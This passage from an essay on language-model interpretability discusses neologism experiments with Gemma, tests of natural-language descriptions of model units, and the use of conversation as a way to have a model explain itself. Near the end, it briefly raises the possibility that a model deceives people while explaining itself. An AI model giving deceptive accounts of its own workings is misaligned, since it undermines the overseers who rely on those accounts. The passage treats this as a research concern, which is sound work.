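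They tried out the idea with Gemma, a language model from Google. To create a word, they added one new vector to the model's vocabulary and trained only that vector, using pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contained the word. The rest of the model stayed the same. They ran three experiments:

- One word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. With the ordinary word, the model never produced the required length on the test prompts. With the new one, it did so much more often.
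- Another word asked for varied answers. When the model had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding the right one. Ten random guesses would give 69%. The new word made its guesses much more varied.
- The last word stood for what the model itself considers a good response. They trained it on responses that Gemma had scored high or low. Gemma then gave "extremely good" responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

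The first two experiments teach the model two human concepts, length and variety, so they don't show that people lack words for the model's concepts. Only the last one tries to express a concept of the model's own, and the difference in scores is modest. The researchers also had to read the responses and describe them in ordinary English to find out what the new word meant. They noticed rich, effusive language when they asked for an extremely good tiramisu recipe, and a refusal when they asked for the opposite. Comparing the new word with plain "good" would help show whether it captures anything different.

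In response to the objection that existing words are enough, Hewitt and colleagues agree that a longer description may be possible for any concept, but argue that people need short words in order to combine ideas, as "house" allows us to say "houseboat". This is a good argument for convenient labels, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim in their title, that we can't understand AI without new words. They also say that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate with a model or control it, but the arithmetic example above shows that researchers can control an output through something the model doesn't normally use.

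The argument is also weaker for structure than for concepts. Anyone can put brackets around "look at" or "not very" and see which words belong together, even if the group has no name in grammar. An explanation can therefore group words differently from human phrases and still be easy to read.

### Checking a translation

Other tools go the opposite way and describe a model's internal states in ordinary language. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys methods that do this for single units and other parts of a model. Researchers typically collect the texts that activate a unit most, then ask a language model to describe what the unit seems to detect.

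Such a description translates the unit's activity into English, and it will use human concepts even where the model has none that match. To check it, researchers need to turn it into a prediction. Suppose the description of a unit is "legal clauses". Researchers can test it in several ways:

- They give another language model the description and some text, and ask it to predict how active the unit will be at each word.
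- They compare the unit's activity on texts that fit the description with its activity on other texts.
- They increase the unit's activity and see whether the output becomes more legal.
- They ask people whether the description seems right.

The last of these mostly measures plausibility. The first is the most common, but its results have often been poor. In an early study of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 descriptions reached a correlation of 0.8 between predicted and real activity. A high correlation is also hard to interpret, because the second model may correctly predict patterns that the description doesn't mention.

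None of these tests requires the unit to match a human concept exactly, but ordinary text may not reveal where the two differ. A unit that responds to "hereby" and "pursuant to" would look like a detector of legal clauses in most documents. Researchers would have to test it on a contract in plain English and a joke that uses legal phrases. Similarly, if a translation describes the model as treating "the keys" as the subject, then swapping in the activation from a sentence with "the key" should change the verb. If the verb stays the same, "subject" in the translation may refer to something else.

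Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose asking the model to explain itself in a conversation, adapting to what the person already understands. They acknowledge that this is hard to evaluate, since the person's replies are part of the method and every conversation goes differently. The method is also a poor choice for a model that might be deceptive. They suggest combining conversation with causal tests, in which researchers would change the model's activations while it explains itself, then compare what it says with what the change did.
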